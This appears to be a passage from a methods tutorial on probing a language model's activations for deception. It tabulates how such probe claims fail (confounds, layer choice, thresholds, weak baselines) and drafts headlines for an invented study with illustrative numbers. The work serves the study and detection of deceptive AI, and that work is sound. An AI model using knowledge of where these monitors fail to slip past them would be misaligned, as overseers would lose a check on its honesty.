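| The labels describe the concept | "The labels record what the prompt asks for, not what the model did." | The probe scores equally well whether or not the model obeyed | Grade the replies and score the two groups separately |
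| No confound explains the score | "We balanced length and topic between the classes. We did not control tone." | AUROC falls below 0.5 when the correlation is reversed | Put both kinds of answer under the same prompt |
| One direction is enough | "One weight vector separates the classes in dataset A. We also tested it on dataset B." | A probe trained on one kind of deception fails on another | Train on each kind and test on the others |
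| The sample is large enough | "The 120 prompts come from 12 templates, and we held out whole templates." | Directions from two halves of the templates have a low cosine | Compute half-sample cosines from the saved activations |
| The layer and token are not a lucky choice | "We chose layer 20 from 32 layers, using only the training templates." | The selected layer changes from fold to fold, or nearby layers do much worse on new data | Plot the score at every layer |
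| The threshold carries over | "The probe flags 1% of 10,000 ordinary replies, with one score per reply." | AUROC is well above 0.5 but balanced accuracy is near 0.5 | Count false alarms among honest replies in the test scenarios |
| The activations add something to the text | "A classifier that reads the prompt and reply scored X, and a network with random layers scored Y." | Either baseline comes close to the probe | Train a word-count classifier on the full text |
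| The model uses the information | "We did not test whether the model uses this information." | Swapping the component changes the output no more than swapping an unrelated one | Swap the component between a few dozen matched prompts |

For the Goldowsky-Dill probe, the most revealing tests were those on shared prompts and thresholds. Neither requires new training data.

### Three headlines for the invented study

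The original headline was "the model represents deception as a direction". With the evidence the researchers have, they could write:

A nearest-centroid rule predicts from layer-20 activations whether a prompt calls for deception. It classified 22 of 24 test prompts correctly, but some of the 24 came from templates also used in training.

They should add how they chose layer 20.

Now suppose they write 120 new prompts, each from its own template, and balance topic, length and mentions of secrets between the classes. They keep layer 20 and use cross-validation, so that they test each prompt with a probe trained on others. The probe is right for 102 prompts, a text-only classifier for 74, and networks with random layers for 78 on average. The headline could then be:

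> "A probe at layer 20 identified whether a prompt calls for deception with 85% accuracy (95% interval 78–90%) on unfamiliar templates. A text classifier reached 62%, and probes on networks with random layers reached 65%."

The probe's advantage over the text-only classifier would be significant by McNemar's test no matter how much their errors overlapped. The wording of the headline is still "whether a prompt calls for deception" because nobody has yet labelled the model's replies.

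For the final version, the researchers measure how likely the model is to mislead and swap the component along Δμ between matched prompts. With the results imagined earlier for this experiment, they could write:

> "On matched prompts, the model uses a component of its layer-20 activation that distinguishes requests for deception from honest requests. Swapping this component transferred 60% of the difference in the log odds of a misleading reply, compared with less than 5% for topic or tone."

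The word "uses" is justified in this version, but only for these prompts and this component. The evidence still doesn't show that deception is a single direction, because 40% of the difference didn't pass through the component and the researchers haven't compared different kinds of deception.
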